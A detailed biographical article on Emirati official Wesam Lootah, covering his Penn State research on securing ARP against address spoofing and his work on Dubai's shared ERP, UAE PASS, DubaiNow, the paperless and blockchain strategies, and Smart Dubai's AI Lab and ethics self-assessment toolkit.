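# Wesam Lootah: A Career in Dubai and Abu Dhabi Digital Government

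## Education, security research and early posts, to about 2014

Wesam Lootah is an Emirati computer scientist and government official. He is a Director General at Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (DGE), where he leads digital transformation across the emirate's government entities. According to the department's biography of him, he is also Digital Government Advisor for GovDigital, the department's digital systems arm. He spent most of his career in Dubai, where he was chief executive of the Smart Dubai programme's technology arm.

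The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruler and its own government below the federal one, so Dubai runs its own digital programme. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, now Dubai's ruler, launched it in 1999 as Dubai eGovernment, to put public services online and give departments shared tools so that each did not have to build its own. Early tools included text messaging, a call centre, online payment, web hosting and a jobs site. In *Dubai eGovernment Case Study* (2006), Rehab Lootah (a different person from Wesam) and Okan Geray put the savings from these tools at 37.1 million dirhams (about $10 million) by the end of 2005. They also counted more than 1,900 government services, 81% of them online in some form, which could mean a page of information, a form to download or a complete transaction with payment.

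At the end of June 2013, a month after launching a "smart government" initiative, Sheikh Mohammed ordered that Dubai e-Government be renamed Dubai Smart Government, according to Gulf News' *Dubai e-Government renamed Dubai Smart Government* (2013). The new name was still in use in July 2015, when Dubai's Executive Council approved a new structure for the organisation, with one division for strategy and customer experience and another for technology, according to Zawya's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves organizational structure of Dubai Smart Gov* (2015). Lootah worked there when it was called Dubai e-Government, left for five years or more, and returned to lead its successor.

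### Degrees

Lootah studied in the United States. The sources agree that he has a master's degree in computer science and engineering from Pennsylvania State University, but they differ on where he earned his bachelor's. The Department of Government Enablement lists Ohio University, in Athens. *Wesam Lootah*, a speaker biography from the technology and arts festival SXSW, lists Ohio State University, a separate and much larger institution in Columbus. So do Dubai Financial Market's *Nominees for the Board of Directors* (2023) and *Wesam Alabbas Lootah*, a profile on the investor-data site Zonebourse.

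Lootah's degree is very probably from Ohio State. SXSW's speakers supply their own descriptions, so that version most likely came from Lootah or his office, and the stock exchange also circulated it when he stood for its board. The simplest explanation for the Abu Dhabi version is that somebody dropped the word "State". None of SXSW, the exchange or DGE gives the degree's subject or year.

### A defence against forged addresses

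At Penn State, Lootah worked under Patrick McDaniel, a network-security researcher who had come from AT&T's research laboratory in August 2004. Lootah, McDaniel and William Enck, a fellow master's student, wrote the paper *TARP* and presented it at the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference in Tucson, Arizona, in December 2005. Lootah's biographies describe him as a published researcher in computer security, and the paper is his only known contribution to the field.

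TARP, the Ticket-based Address Resolution Protocol, fixes an old weakness in how machines on a local network find each other. Each machine has an IP address, which the network's operator assigns and can change, and a hardware (MAC) address, which belongs to its network card. Software addresses its data to an IP address, but the last hop across the local network needs the hardware address. The Address Resolution Protocol (ARP) finds the hardware address that matches a given IP address.

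An office network might have a laptop, a router that connects it to the internet, and a machine under an attacker's control. The laptop knows the router's IP address, say 10.0.0.1, but needs its hardware address, so it broadcasts a request to the whole local network. ARP has no way to check who sent a reply, so the attacker's machine can answer before the router does and pair 10.0.0.1 with its own hardware address. The laptop stores that pair and sends all its internet traffic to the attacker. A second forged reply, sent to the router, pairs the laptop's IP address with the attacker's hardware address and captures the traffic coming back. The attacker can forward the data in both directions, reading or altering it without the laptop's owner noticing, or discard it, which cuts off the laptop's connection.

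Some operating system behaviors make this easier. Tian, Butler and colleagues (2017) note in *Securing ARP/NDP From the Ground Up* that when several replies arrive, most systems keep either the first or the latest. Linux rejects replies to requests it did not send, but it also learns addresses from other machines' requests, so an attacker can plant a false address pair in a request. An entry stays in the Linux table for around 20 minutes.

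TARP adds a central issuer. The network's operator gives the issuer a private signing key, and every machine on the network holds the matching public key. Each machine gets a ticket, signed by the issuer, that pairs its IP address with its hardware address until a stated time. When the router answers the laptop's request, it attaches its ticket to the ordinary ARP reply. The laptop stores the pair only after checking the signature and the expiry time. The attacker's machine can still send a reply, but it has no ticket pairing 10.0.0.1 with its own hardware address, and nobody can make one without the issuer's private key.

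TARP reduces overhead by having tickets signed in advance. In S-ARP, an earlier scheme, each machine signs every reply as it sends it, and the receiver may have to fetch that machine's public key from a central server before checking the signature. In TARP, the issuer signs a ticket once and the machine reuses it until it expires. The receiver already has the only public key it needs. That leaves one signature check per reply, and in a common scheme such as RSA, checking a signature takes far less computing than making one. In tests of their own Linux version, Lootah, Enck and McDaniel found that TARP reduced the overhead of securing ARP by up to two orders of magnitude, or about a hundredfold, compared with existing protocols.

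Reusing tickets also creates a security weakness, because a ticket proves that the issuer approved a pair of addresses, but not that the machine presenting it is the one it describes. Tickets travel openly across the network, so an attacker can copy one. A copy of the router's ticket is not enough to divert traffic, since it still carries the router's hardware address. But many network cards let their owner change that address. An attacker who sets a card to the router's address and waits for the router to go offline can present the copied ticket and take its place. A similar problem arises when an operator moves an IP address to a new machine, because the old machine's ticket stays valid until it expires. Shorter lifetimes reduce the time in which a ticket can be misused, but they create more work for the issuer.

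Distributing tickets is extra work on a network where machines come and go. In *TARP*, the longer version for the journal *Computer Networks*, Lootah, Enck and McDaniel (2007) addressed this by linking ticket distribution to DHCP, the service that assigns a machine its IP address when it joins. The machine can then collect its address and ticket together.

TARP apparently saw little use. Ten years after the journal version, Tian and colleagues judged that earlier defences for ARP, among which they cite TARP, had not come into wide use. They blamed special network configurations, heavy overheads and fundamental changes to ARP, without saying which fault belonged to which scheme. If the last criticism applies to TARP, it conflicts with its designers' aim of staying compatible with existing equipment. Tickets travel inside existing ARP messages, but they don't protect a machine until somebody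 installs software that checks them, and Tian and colleagues point out that the world's devices will never all switch over on the same day.

Their own replacement, arpsec, does not change the protocol. It checks each reply against logical rules and a record of earlier address pairs. If that check is inconclusive, it challenges the other machine to prove its identity and the state of its software, using a security chip found in most modern computers. Arpsec added between 7% and 15.4% overhead to ordinary ARP, less than either S-ARP or TARP in their comparison. McDaniel, who had helped design TARP, co-wrote the paper that made this comparison.

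### Dubai eGovernment and the shared ERP

According to SXSW, Lootah was Head of Application Services at Dubai eGovernment from 2002 to 2007 and led the introduction of "unified business process and ERP" across Dubai's government entities. Those dates overlap with his time at Penn State. McDaniel's curriculum vitae, *Patrick Drew McDaniel*, lists Lootah's master's degree under spring 2006, and the December 2005 conference paper gives the Penn State laboratory as Lootah's affiliation. Lootah can only have worked with McDaniel there after August 2004. He most likely kept his Dubai post and took about two years of study leave, though none of his biographies mentions leave. If so, other people presumably ran the ERP work for much of the period credited to him.

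ERP, or enterprise resource planning, is software that runs an organisation's finance, staffing, purchasing and stock from one set of records. When a department without an ERP orders fifty computers, clerks in purchasing, stores and accounts each enter the order in their own system, and someone later has to reconcile the three records. An ERP uses a single record of the order to reserve money in the department's budget, update the list of assets on delivery, and send the invoice for payment against the original order.

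When a whole government shares one ERP, the finance department can also compare spending across departments because they all use the same accounting categories. Suppliers register only once, and small departments get software they could never have justified buying for themselves. But every department has to give up its own way of approving leave or placing orders, which is often the hard part of the project. A fault in the shared system can also stop work in every department at once.

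Dubai's version, the Government Resource Planning System (GRPS), runs on software from the American company Oracle with custom additions. It is unclear when the system began, or whether Lootah was there at the time. Digital Dubai's *GovTech SNG GTMI Survey* (2022), the emirate's answers to a World Bank questionnaire, dates the finance and staffing parts to 2001, a year before Lootah's post started. *The Government Resource Planning (GRP) Human Resource Management System (HRMS)*, a 2025 prize contest entry published by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, dates the staffing part to 2003. If 2001 is right, Lootah took over an existing system and spread it through the government, roughly as his SXSW biography describes.

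By the time he was chief executive, the system was very large. In March 2021 he said in McKinsey's *A city in the palm of your hand* that over 70,000 employees in more than 70 government entities benefited from it. The Government of Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Customs Joins Smart Dubai’s Integrated Government Resource Planning Systems* gave the official count that January as 72 departments and more than 75,000 employees, but only 7,000 employees worked in the system every day. Most of the rest presumably used it just to get paid and request leave, and about 55,000, from 58 bodies, could use its staff app. Money may be a better measure of the system's importance, since the Media Office estimated that 95% of the Dubai government's budget passed through it. By the time of the 2025 contest entry, the staffing part served over 85 entities.

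The savings are harder to establish. Lootah told McKinsey that shared services of this kind had saved the government "billions of dollars". The Government of Dubai Media Office credited GRPS with saving 4.3 billion dirhams, about $1.2 billion, from 2003 to 2015. Even if savings had continued at the same yearly rate until Lootah spoke, the total would have been less than $2 billion. There is also some doubt about what the 4.3 billion covers, because an announcement that Digital Dubai gave the World Bank as evidence attributes the same sum to the government's "smart services" over 12 years, a much broader category. Dubai's digital authority, the government's financial auditor and an outside firm audit the system every year, but Dubai does not make the reports public, so outsiders cannot check the figure against them.

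### Emaar and Dubai World Trade Centre

Lootah then became Director of Information Technology at Emaar Properties, the developer that was building what is now the Burj Khalifa. He led the introduction of an ERP and sales software across its foreign subsidiaries. SXSW lists Pakistan, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Canada but gives no dates for the job. His jobs before and after it leave room only for 2007 to 2009.

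Company announcements from those years fit this account, though they do not mention him. Zawya (2009), citing a press release, reported that Emaar Pakistan was the first of Emaar's foreign operations to go live with Oracle's business software, on 1 January 2008. The project took six months, so it must have started in mid-2007, about when Lootah changed jobs. The system linked eleven modules, including finance, purchasing and property sales, and the company could use it to run the launch of a new development as buyers signed up. Emaar's operations in Turkey, Jordan, Egypt and Saudi Arabia were only starting to install the software in May 2009. The Saudi business had announced its ERP system the previous November, but TradeArabia's *Emaar ME launches ERP system* (2008) mostly describes what the system would do. Much of the foreign programme was therefore probably unfinished when Lootah left.

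From 2009 to 2012 he was Vice President for Information Technology at Dubai World Trade Centre, a state-owned company that has run exhibitions and conferences since 1979. It has more than two million square feet of event space to rent, according to Investment Corporation of Dubai's *Dubai World Trade Centre*. He introduced an ERP, software to manage the sales staff's work, and a customer relationship management system, which keeps a company's dealings with each client in one place. The ERP was his third in a row and the first for a single company on one main site. No figures for its cost or results seem to have been published.

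The sources don't show what Lootah did for the next two or three years. SXSW lists his post as chief executive directly after the World Trade Centre, and Zonebourse dates that post from 1 January 2015 with nothing listed before it. Lootah told McKinsey that nearly two-thirds of his career had been in the public sector, which allows a rough estimate of when he returned to government. Counted from 2002 to March 2021, two-thirds is between 12 and 13 years. If he considered both Emaar and the World Trade Centre private-sector jobs, he was back in government by about 2013 or 2014, before his reported start as chief executive. If he counted the state-owned World Trade Centre as public, he returned in about 2016, after that date. An earlier return to Dubai Smart Government in a less senior post would fit the first estimate, but no source records one.

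## Chief executive of the Smart Dubai Government Establishment, 2015 to 2021

Lootah became chief executive of the Smart Dubai Government Establishment, the technology arm of Smart Dubai, on 1 December 2015. Smart Dubai was a group of public bodies under a Director General, Aisha Bin Bishr. People often shorten Lootah's title to "CEO of Smart Dubai", which overstates his role because he ran only one of those bodies.

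### The laws and the appointment

Sheikh Mohammed created the first two bodies through laws that took effect on 26 November 2015, according to a state news agency report published by Khaleej Times as *New laws to boost Dubai's Smart City project* (2015). Law No. 29 set up what became the Smart Dubai Office, which was to write the city's digital strategy, approve the related plans and budgets, and propose changes to legislation. Every government entity had to cooperate with the Office. Its first head, Bin Bishr, had led the Smart Dubai task force since March 2014, according to INSEAD's *H.E. Dr. Aisha Bin Bishr*.

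Law No. 30 set up the Establishment to do the technical work. The Establishment replaced Dubai Smart Government and provided the systems that departments shared for finance, purchasing, staffing, email and archiving. GRPS was the largest of these systems. The Establishment could propose a digital strategy for the government, but the Office had to approve it.

Law No. 2 of 2016 created a third body, the Dubai Data Establishment, to regulate how government entities published and exchanged data. It was a subsidiary of the Office with its own chief executive, Younis Al Ali, according to SAMENA Council's *Dubai to become smartest city in the world by 2017*, so the city's data programme was outside Lootah's job. In 2020 the Office became the Smart Dubai Department, according to Emirates 24/7's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues Law on Smart Dubai*. Another law that year required the data body's chief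 executive to report to Smart Dubai's Director General, according to Dubai Media's *Mohammed bin Rashid amends Law on the Establishment of Dubai Data Establishment*. Lootah presumably reported to Bin Bishr too, but this is uncertain because the news agency's summary of Law No. 30 gives the Smart Dubai Government Establishment its own Director General and doesn't mention a chief executive.

Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, Dubai's crown prince and chairman of the Executive Council, approved Lootah's appointment in Executive Council Resolution No. 58 of 2015. The agency's report calls the post CEO of the Dubai Smart City "Office", and Gulf News' *Work as a team to build UAE's future* repeats the wording. "Office" is almost certainly a mistake for "Establishment". The Office already had a Director General, and the agency's report places its deputy head at the Establishment in one paragraph and at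 the Office in another. Later government announcements consistently name Lootah as head of the Establishment.

The resolution also rules out the start date of 1 January 2015 on Zonebourse. The Establishment did not exist then, and Ahmed Bin Humaidan was still Director General of its predecessor in July, as the Dubai Media Office (2015) reported. Zonebourse probably had only the year and filled in 1 January. If Lootah returned to government only in December 2015, his "nearly two-thirds" in the public sector must include his time at the World Trade Centre.

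### DubaiNow

The DubaiNow app combines services from different departments, so residents can pay traffic fines and electricity bills or top up road-toll accounts in one place. In Smart Dubai's *Phase One of Dubai Paperless Strategy to Be Completed* (2018), Lootah said that by August 2018 the app offered 61 services, had 817,614 downloads, and had handled 5.7 million transactions worth 2.9 billion dirhams (about $790 million). The average transaction was roughly 500 dirhams, which suggests that people used the app mostly to pay bills and fines.

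By his McKinsey interview in March 2021, the app had over 130 services, more than a million downloads and more than a billion dollars in payments. The number of services had doubled, but if the round figures for downloads and payments are close to the true totals, both had grown far more slowly. Downloads are also a weak measure of use, since they include people who tried the app once and deleted it.

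Lootah wanted the app to follow a resident's task from start to finish, including the parts that government doesn't handle. Someone buying a car needs registration, insurance and perhaps a loan, so his team brought private companies into the process. Designers, engineers and operations staff worked together in one office and could make their own decisions about the product. He credited this arrangement, which predated the pandemic, with keeping the technical, business and policy sides aligned.

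In 2018 Smart Dubai expected the DubaiNow app to host every fully digitised government service by 2021, but it did not. At the end of 2021, Dubai Media Office's *Dubai has become the world's first paperless government* counted more than 130 services on DubaiNow and more than 1,800 digital services across the government. The gap is very wide, although many of the 1,800 presumably serve companies and the two counts may define a service differently.

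### UAE PASS

An app that connects departments must be able to identify its users. Before 2018 the UAE had two main digital identities, DubaiID and SmartPass, and people also had separate usernames for individual services. *UAEPASS*, a presentation by the federal telecommunications regulator (TRA), reports more than 1.2 million users for one system and more than 185,000 for the other. Neither worked everywhere, and people still had to visit an office to sign documents.

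Smart Dubai and the regulator agreed in October 2017 to build a single digital identity for the whole country. They launched it as UAE PASS a year later at GITEX, Dubai's annual technology fair. Smart Dubai (2018) listed the other partners as Abu Dhabi's digital authority, the private company DarkMatter Group, and the Dubai Electronic Security Centre, which supplied the digital certificates. The announcements don't separate the work of Lootah's Establishment from that of the rest of Smart Dubai.

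UAE PASS logs people in through OAuth 2.0, a common internet standard. A resident who wants to see an electricity bill opens the utility's website and chooses UAE PASS. The website redirects the resident to UAE PASS, which sends an approval request to the resident's phone. UAE PASS then sends back a code, which the utility's server exchanges for an access token that lets it fetch the resident's details. The utility never handles the resident's PIN and doesn't have to run its own identity system.

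To sign a document, software first reduces it to a hash, a short string that changes if anybody alters the text. UAE PASS returns a signed version of the hash, and the service embeds it in the document. Anyone can later check that the signature is genuine and the text is unchanged. The signed tickets in TARP, Lootah's student project, use the same family of techniques.

A visitor who had confirmed only an email address and phone number got a basic profile, which could be used only to log in. Signing required a verified profile, and at launch users had to take an identity document to a kiosk to get one. The system replaced repeated visits to government offices with a single visit.

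A shared identity also concentrates risk. Every login passes through UAE PASS, so whoever operates it could learn which services a person uses and when. An attacker who takes over one account may be able to reach all the services linked to it. Bin Bishr said at the launch that the system improved security and confidentiality. The partners did not explain in their announcement what login records the operator would keep or who could see them.

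Few people switched to UAE PASS at first. Dubai made it the only digital identity for its government services from 1 May 2020, a year and a half after its launch. The Dubai Media Office reported about 200,000 users at the time, far fewer than the 1.2 million on the larger earlier system. By March 2021, Lootah was reporting more than a million users and over 6,000 connected services. It is hard to tell how much of the fivefold rise came from the mandate, because the pandemic closed offices and pushed people online in the same months.

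### Invest in Dubai and "rules as code"

Lootah expected DubaiNow to meet 80 to 90 per cent of residents' and businesses' needs. One exception was starting a company, for which Sheikh Mohammed launched a separate website, Invest in Dubai, on 2 February 2021, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs meeting of Dubai Executive Council* (2021). Smart Dubai developed the site with Dubai Economy, the emirate's economic department. Founders could choose a type of business, collect the approvals, open a bank account and receive a trade licence in one place.

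The main difficulty was that the rules varied by type of business. A grocery shop and a chemical plant need different approvals from different departments, and Al Bawaba's *Dubai Launches New Platform to Facilitate Starting Businesses* (2021) put the number of business activities on the site at around 2,000. Lootah told McKinsey that his team could not write every rule into the software by hand. The team built a layer between the officials who set the rules and the code that applies them, an approach known as "rules as code".

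His example was a minimum size for restaurants. If the municipality's health and safety officials decide that a restaurant needs at least 250 square feet (about 23 square metres) to be safe, an official enters that rule in readable form. The system translates it into machine code and checks every new application against it. An application with 240 square feet would fail immediately, while one with 260 would go on to the next requirement. If the officials later raised the minimum to 300, they would change the readable rule, and no programmer would have to find and rewrite the old number.

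Lootah said the platform needed 2,000 variations of rules and regulations. That matches the number of business activities, so he probably meant one set of requirements for each activity. Many of those sets must overlap. For instance, a food-hygiene rule might apply to restaurants, cafés and caterers. Entering it once is much safer than copying it into three programs, because a later change might not be made in all three.

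The method works best for rules that depend on a number or a yes-or-no answer. Software can compare 240 with 250, but it can't decide from a form whether a kitchen is clean. It also applies mistakes consistently, so an official who typed 2,500 instead of 250 would block every small restaurant in the city until somebody noticed. Lootah's solution was to link each rule in the system to the decree behind it so that people could compare them. His team was still doing this in March 2021.

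Licensing did get faster for some businesses. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai issues 72,152 new business licences in 2021* counted 15,196 "instant licences", which the site issues within five minutes, up from 2,884 in 2020. If the yearly totals include them, their share of new licences rose from about 7% to 21%. But instant licences existed before the site, and they let a business use a virtual address for its first year. A company without premises has no floor area to check, so these numbers are weak evidence of how the system handled businesses that need premises, such as restaurants.

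Lootah said the whole process was done "100 percent digitally", which was probably an overstatement. According to Zawya's *Next generation Invest in Dubai platform unveiled at GITEX Global 2025*, a new version would let investors complete the licensing process online across corporate structures, legal forms and branch licences. This implies that some of these cases still needed other channels four years later.

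### The blockchain strategy

A blockchain is a record of which several organisations hold identical copies. Each new batch of entries includes a fingerprint of the previous batch, so the other holders can detect any change to an old entry. Sheikh Hamdan announced a blockchain strategy in October 2016, and Smart Dubai ran it with the Dubai Future Foundation. Its goal, according to the UAE Government's *Dubai Blockchain Strategy*, was to make Dubai the first city "fully powered by blockchain by 2020".

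Lootah promoted the strategy in public. In his government blog post *Blockchain Technology* (2017), he contrasted Dubai's early start with the reluctance of other countries. In Entrepreneur Middle East's *Dubai Smart Government's Wesam Lootah On Leveraging Blockchain's Potential In The UAE*, he predicted that people would use blockchain to exchange money, stocks and real estate.

The results fell well short of a city that runs on blockchain. Smart Dubai spent most of 2017 choosing and designing uses for blockchain with government entities, which began building them in 2018. Lootah presented the outcome on 26 January 2020, according to a Khaleej Times column. Dubai Media Office's *Smart Dubai Announces Achievements of Dubai Blockchain Strategy 2020* listed a shared platform, a policy and the "ongoing implementation" of 24 uses in eight sectors. Some were unfinished, but Smart Dubai's *Dubai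 Blockchain Strategy 2020 Achievement Report* marks money transfers between the UAE and India, an insurance settlement platform and the settlement of payments through Dubai Pay as fully implemented.

The original goal was a poor fit for Dubai anyway. Blockchain is most useful when organisations need a common record but don't trust any one of them to keep it, as might be true of insurers settling claims with each other. Dubai's departments were mostly not in that position, because Lootah's central body already ran shared systems for them.

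### The Paperless Strategy

Sheikh Hamdan launched the Dubai Paperless Strategy in February 2018, promising that no government employee or customer would need to print a document after 2021. The strategy gave Smart Dubai a single number to track across the whole government. Lootah called paper "just a proxy" for his goal of redesigning the services themselves.

The first version of that number was much too high. Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Hamdan launches Dubai Paperless Strategy* quotes the crown prince saying that the government used more than a billion sheets a year, and Smart Dubai repeated the figure that November. By March 2021, Lootah was using a starting point of 325 million. Smart Dubai does not seem to have explained the change. The billion was probably a guess that was replaced by a count from the first phase, which included a survey of six entities' internal documents, papers issued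 to customers and papers that customers brought in.

Lootah described three pillars to McKinsey: technology, legislation and culture. On the technical side, a UAE PASS login replaced the photocopied passport, and GRPS replaced internal forms. Software alone was not enough because some laws required paper originals as proof of a transaction or an appearance in court, as OpenGov Asia (2018) noted. The cultural work involved persuading staff and customers to stop printing out of habit. Smart Dubai brought entities into the program in groups, held dozens of workshops for them, and initially asked each group to halve its paper use. The first six entities had cut theirs by 57% by the end of 2018.

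By April 2020, fourteen entities had cut 169 million of the 261 million sheets of paper they used each year, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Paperless Strategy*. More than half of the saving, 91 million sheets, came from changes to some 250 customer services, and another 56 million came from changes to 500 internal processes. The remaining 22 million or so presumably came from people choosing to print less.

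In his McKinsey interview, Lootah said paper use had fallen by 80 to 82 per cent. He gave the interview in March, soon after Smart Dubai named its first four fully digital entities, which dates it to 2021. That month, the Dubai Media Office quoted him giving the exact reduction across 41 entities as 82.82 per cent, or 269.8 million sheets.

Smart Dubai also claimed large savings in money and working time. Its *Dubai Government Cuts Annual Paper Consumption by 74 Million Pieces* (2019) has the earliest of the four sets of figures below. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

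| Announced | Entities | Sheets saved (millions) | Hours saved (millions) | Dirhams saved (millions) | Minutes per sheet | Dirhams per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 15 | 74 | 3.5 | 335 | 2.8 | 96 |
| April 2020 | 14 | 169.3 | 7.7 | 725 | 2.7 | 94 |
| March 2021 | 41 | 269.8 | 12.1 | 1,130 | 2.7 | 93 |
| December 2021 | 45 | 336 | 14 | 1,300 | 2.5 | 93 |

The last two columns vary little. Each sheet saves between two and a half and three minutes, and each hour is worth about 95 dirhams ($26), whether the sheet belonged to the police or the tourism department. The ratios would almost certainly have varied more if Smart Dubai had measured time and spending separately. It looks as though staff multiplied the number of sheets by a standard time, and the total time by a standard hourly cost. That is a reasonable way to estimate savings, but it means the 1.3 billion dirhams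 (about $354 million) is mostly the value of employees' time. The government would spend that much less only if it employed fewer people or avoided hiring more, and the announcements don't mention either.

It is also unclear whether the savings are yearly or cumulative. The dirham totals are probably yearly, even where the wording suggests a running total, because they rise in step with the sheet counts, which are yearly reductions. Lootah also told McKinsey that the government would save "more than $250 million annually".

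In June 2021 a new law placed the Establishment under the authority now called Digital Dubai, and Lootah stayed on as its chief executive. That October, in Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Completes 98% of Its Paperless Strategy's Objectives*, he credited the strategy's progress to redesigned procedures, digital identity and signatures, wider use of resource planning systems, and new legislation. Sheikh Hamdan declared the strategy complete in December and called Dubai's government the first in the world to be paperless. The final total of 336 million sheets of paper exceeded the original figure of 325 million because more entities had joined.

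All these figures come from the government, and its announcements name no outside auditor. "Paperless" meant only that the government had stopped requiring paper, which it put at 336 million sheets a year. People who preferred paper could still print their documents at service centres or typing centres, the shops that prepare official forms for customers, so some of those sheets may still have been printed.

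## Artificial intelligence at Smart Dubai, 2017 to 2021

Smart Dubai's first public service to use artificial intelligence (AI) was Saad, a chatbot that answered questions about starting a business. Lootah's Establishment, Dubai's Department of Economic Development and IBM launched it in October 2016. Saad ran on IBM's Watson software and used the department's data to answer questions such as which documents a coffee shop needed. By November 2017 it was called Rashid, according to Al Bawaba's *Smart Dubai Organises Training Workshop to Help Implement Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2017).

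Few people used Saad at first. In *Dubai's Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, an interview with Nicolas Miailhe for the Veolia Institute's review, Lootah said it averaged 1,054 conversations a month between October 2016 and July 2017, or about 35 a day. Users asked around 8,000 questions a month, seven or eight per conversation. They may have asked that many because they found Saad useful, or because its first answer rarely told them what they needed to know.

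### The AI Lab

Smart Dubai and IBM announced their AI Lab on 27 March 2017, at a workshop the Establishment held for other government bodies, according to WAM's *Smart Dubai launches development roadmap for artificial intelligence* (2017). The Buzz Business' *Smart Dubai Office and IBM collaborate on Dubai's Cognitive Roadmap* dates the Lab to February, probably because the partners unveiled their wider AI plan that month. The work began later. Khaleej Times' *Dubai to introduce robots in government services soon* reported that the first 200 trainees would start in April. The first training workshop for government entities took place in July.

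Sources differ on whether the Lab belonged to the Smart Dubai Office or the Establishment. TahawulTech's *Smart Dubai teams up with IBM for AI Lab launch* credits the Establishment, but Lootah told Miailhe that the Office had created it with IBM. The Office probably owned the Lab, and Lootah's staff probably ran the early workshops and did much of the technical work, since introducing new technology across the government was the Establishment's job.

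The Lab trained staff and helped government entities build prototypes and turn them into services. The entities chose which problems to work on. Lootah said they considered how suitable a problem was for AI, how good their data was, and what the service would gain in money, innovation or public happiness. IBM supplied training and expertise and built trial versions, all free to the entities. It had a commercial reason to do so, because its regional head, Amr Refaat, wanted government agencies to adapt the Saad platform for their own services.

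Five entities attended the July 2017 workshop and seven attended the next one in November. In 2019, Bin Bishr wrote in The National's *As the world tiptoes towards the Fourth Industrial Revolution* that 20 workshops in 2018 had produced more than 100 possible uses of AI, and that the Lab and its partners were turning 43 of them into concepts and pilots.

Far fewer can be identified as actual projects. Smart Dubai's *AI self assessment tool has been used on 18 AI use cases* (2020) names three from the Lab: a school finder for the education regulator, a system that detects when emergency-room patients are getting worse, and software that assesses the risk of customs declarations. Smart Dubai said the Lab applied its ethics questionnaire to every project under development, but counted only these three. If the Lab did use the questionnaire every time, most of the 43 had either stalled or not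 got far enough to assess. Smart Dubai did not report how well the three systems worked.

### Lootah on jobs, skills and risk

Lootah wanted AI to shorten processing times, cut costs and help officials make decisions. He also hoped to use it to capture what experienced government employees knew. Saad did this on a small scale, since government specialists trained it on new subjects as users asked about them.

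The interview's best-known theme, "augmented intelligence", comes mainly from IBM's Tarek Saeed, whose introduction describes AI extending human abilities and creating new forms of employment. The review lists the phrase as a keyword, but Lootah spoke only of "augmenting AI solutions into government services", by which he apparently meant adding AI to them.

At the March 2017 workshop, he had acknowledged the worry about "how machines will do human jobs" but called the change "a golden opportunity for a better and happier future". He did not say which jobs might be lost or what would happen to the people who held them. His practical answer was training for university students as well as government staff. He told the workshop that acquiring the latest technology had become the easiest part and that "employing and humanising" it mattered most.

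Miailhe asked Lootah how the government handled liability if Saad gave someone wrong information about taxes or licences. Lootah replied that Saad took current data from government systems and that experts kept training it. Those measures make mistakes less likely but don't determine who pays when an entrepreneur rents the wrong premises because of a bad answer. Neither of them raised bias, privacy or the difficulty of explaining an AI system's decisions, which matter less for a chatbot that gives out licensing information than for software that assesses patients or customs declarations.

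### The AI ethics toolkit

Smart Dubai launched its Ethical AI Toolkit on 8 January 2019 (Smart Dubai, 2019). A worldwide survey of ethics guidelines, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), dates it "2018?", apparently a guess. Bin Bishr said the need for the toolkit became clear as the Lab's projects progressed, because AI systems in Dubai had to be ethical for people of more than 200 nationalities and ethnicities. Smart Dubai consulted public bodies, including the Roads and Transport Authority (RTA), and companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google. Its announcement doesn't mention any group that represents residents.

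The toolkit has four principles, which Song (2023), in *Case study of the U4SSC Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities*, sets out in full:

- **Ethics:** AI systems should be fair, accountable, transparent, and as explainable as technically possible.
- **Security:** they should be safe, secure and under human control, and unable to hurt, destroy or deceive people autonomously.
- **Humanity:** they should have human values and benefit society, and there should be a plan for a future with increasingly intelligent systems.
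- **Inclusiveness:** they should respect privacy and promote freedom and dignity, everyone should share the benefits, and governing AI should be a global effort.

Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics* gives detailed guidelines only for the first principle, and the questionnaire covers only that principle's four parts: fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability. Privacy comes under Inclusiveness, so a system could score well while handling personal data badly.

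Smart Dubai intended the toolkit for government entities, companies and interested individuals. Organisations that build or use AI systems are meant to fill in the questionnaire, ideally starting when they first have the idea for a system. Smart Dubai's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool* describes the guidelines as "recommended instead of compulsory" and states that nobody will audit or check the answers.

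Suppose a public body wants software to rank applications for a housing benefit. The body first describes the system and classifies the decisions involved as non-significant, significant or critical. The UAE Government's *AI Ethics* (2022), a federal document based partly on Dubai's guidelines, defines a significant decision as one that could have a significant impact on at least one person's circumstances. A critical decision has especially high stakes, such as a criminal verdict that carries a life sentence. Decisions about a family's housing benefit are at least significant, even if an official makes the final decision, because the ranking still influences the outcome.

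The body then rates its own performance on each guideline. A "full" rating earns 1 point, "partial" earns 0.7 and "none" earns 0. Guidelines worded as "should" count for more than those worded as "should consider". Smart Dubai's explanation of the scoring does not give the exact weights, so the example below assumes 2 and 1. The example uses six guidelines on fairness and accountability from the federal document, with invented ratings.

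| Guideline | Weight | The body's answer | Points | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the system for prejudiced decisions | 2 | Partial: tested by sex, but not by disability | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Consider whether people in the same circumstances get equal treatment | 1 | Full | 1 | 1 |
| Apply quality checks as strict as those for a human decision-maker | 2 | Full | 1 | 2 |
| Consider naming people to investigate and correct any harm | 1 | Full | 1 | 1 |
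| Let applicants challenge a decision | 2 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Consider having people review those challenges | 1 | None | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | | | **5.4 (60%)** |

Smart Dubai considers a score above 70% "decent" and one between 50% and 70% moderate. An organisation that scores below 50% should do more to reduce the risks before it goes ahead. The housing body is in the middle band, but it also gets a red alert because it has done nothing to let applicants challenge a decision, which is an important guideline. Smart Dubai advises fixing such gaps before continuing. If the body set up an appeals process in which caseworkers could overturn the result, its score would rise to 93%. The body could also ignore the alert and launch the system unchanged.

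The federal guidelines recommend an external audit for systems that make critical decisions. Each body classifies its own decisions, and it can avoid this recommendation by classifying them as significant rather than critical.

The scoring is also generous. A body that answers "partial" to everything scores exactly 70%, whatever the weights, and changing one answer to "full" puts it in the top band. Such a body would probably get no red alerts, since those are for guidelines on which an organisation has taken no measures. Smart Dubai does warn that even a score of 100% means only that a system meets a minimum set of guidelines, not that it is fully ethical.

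### Lootah's part in the toolkit

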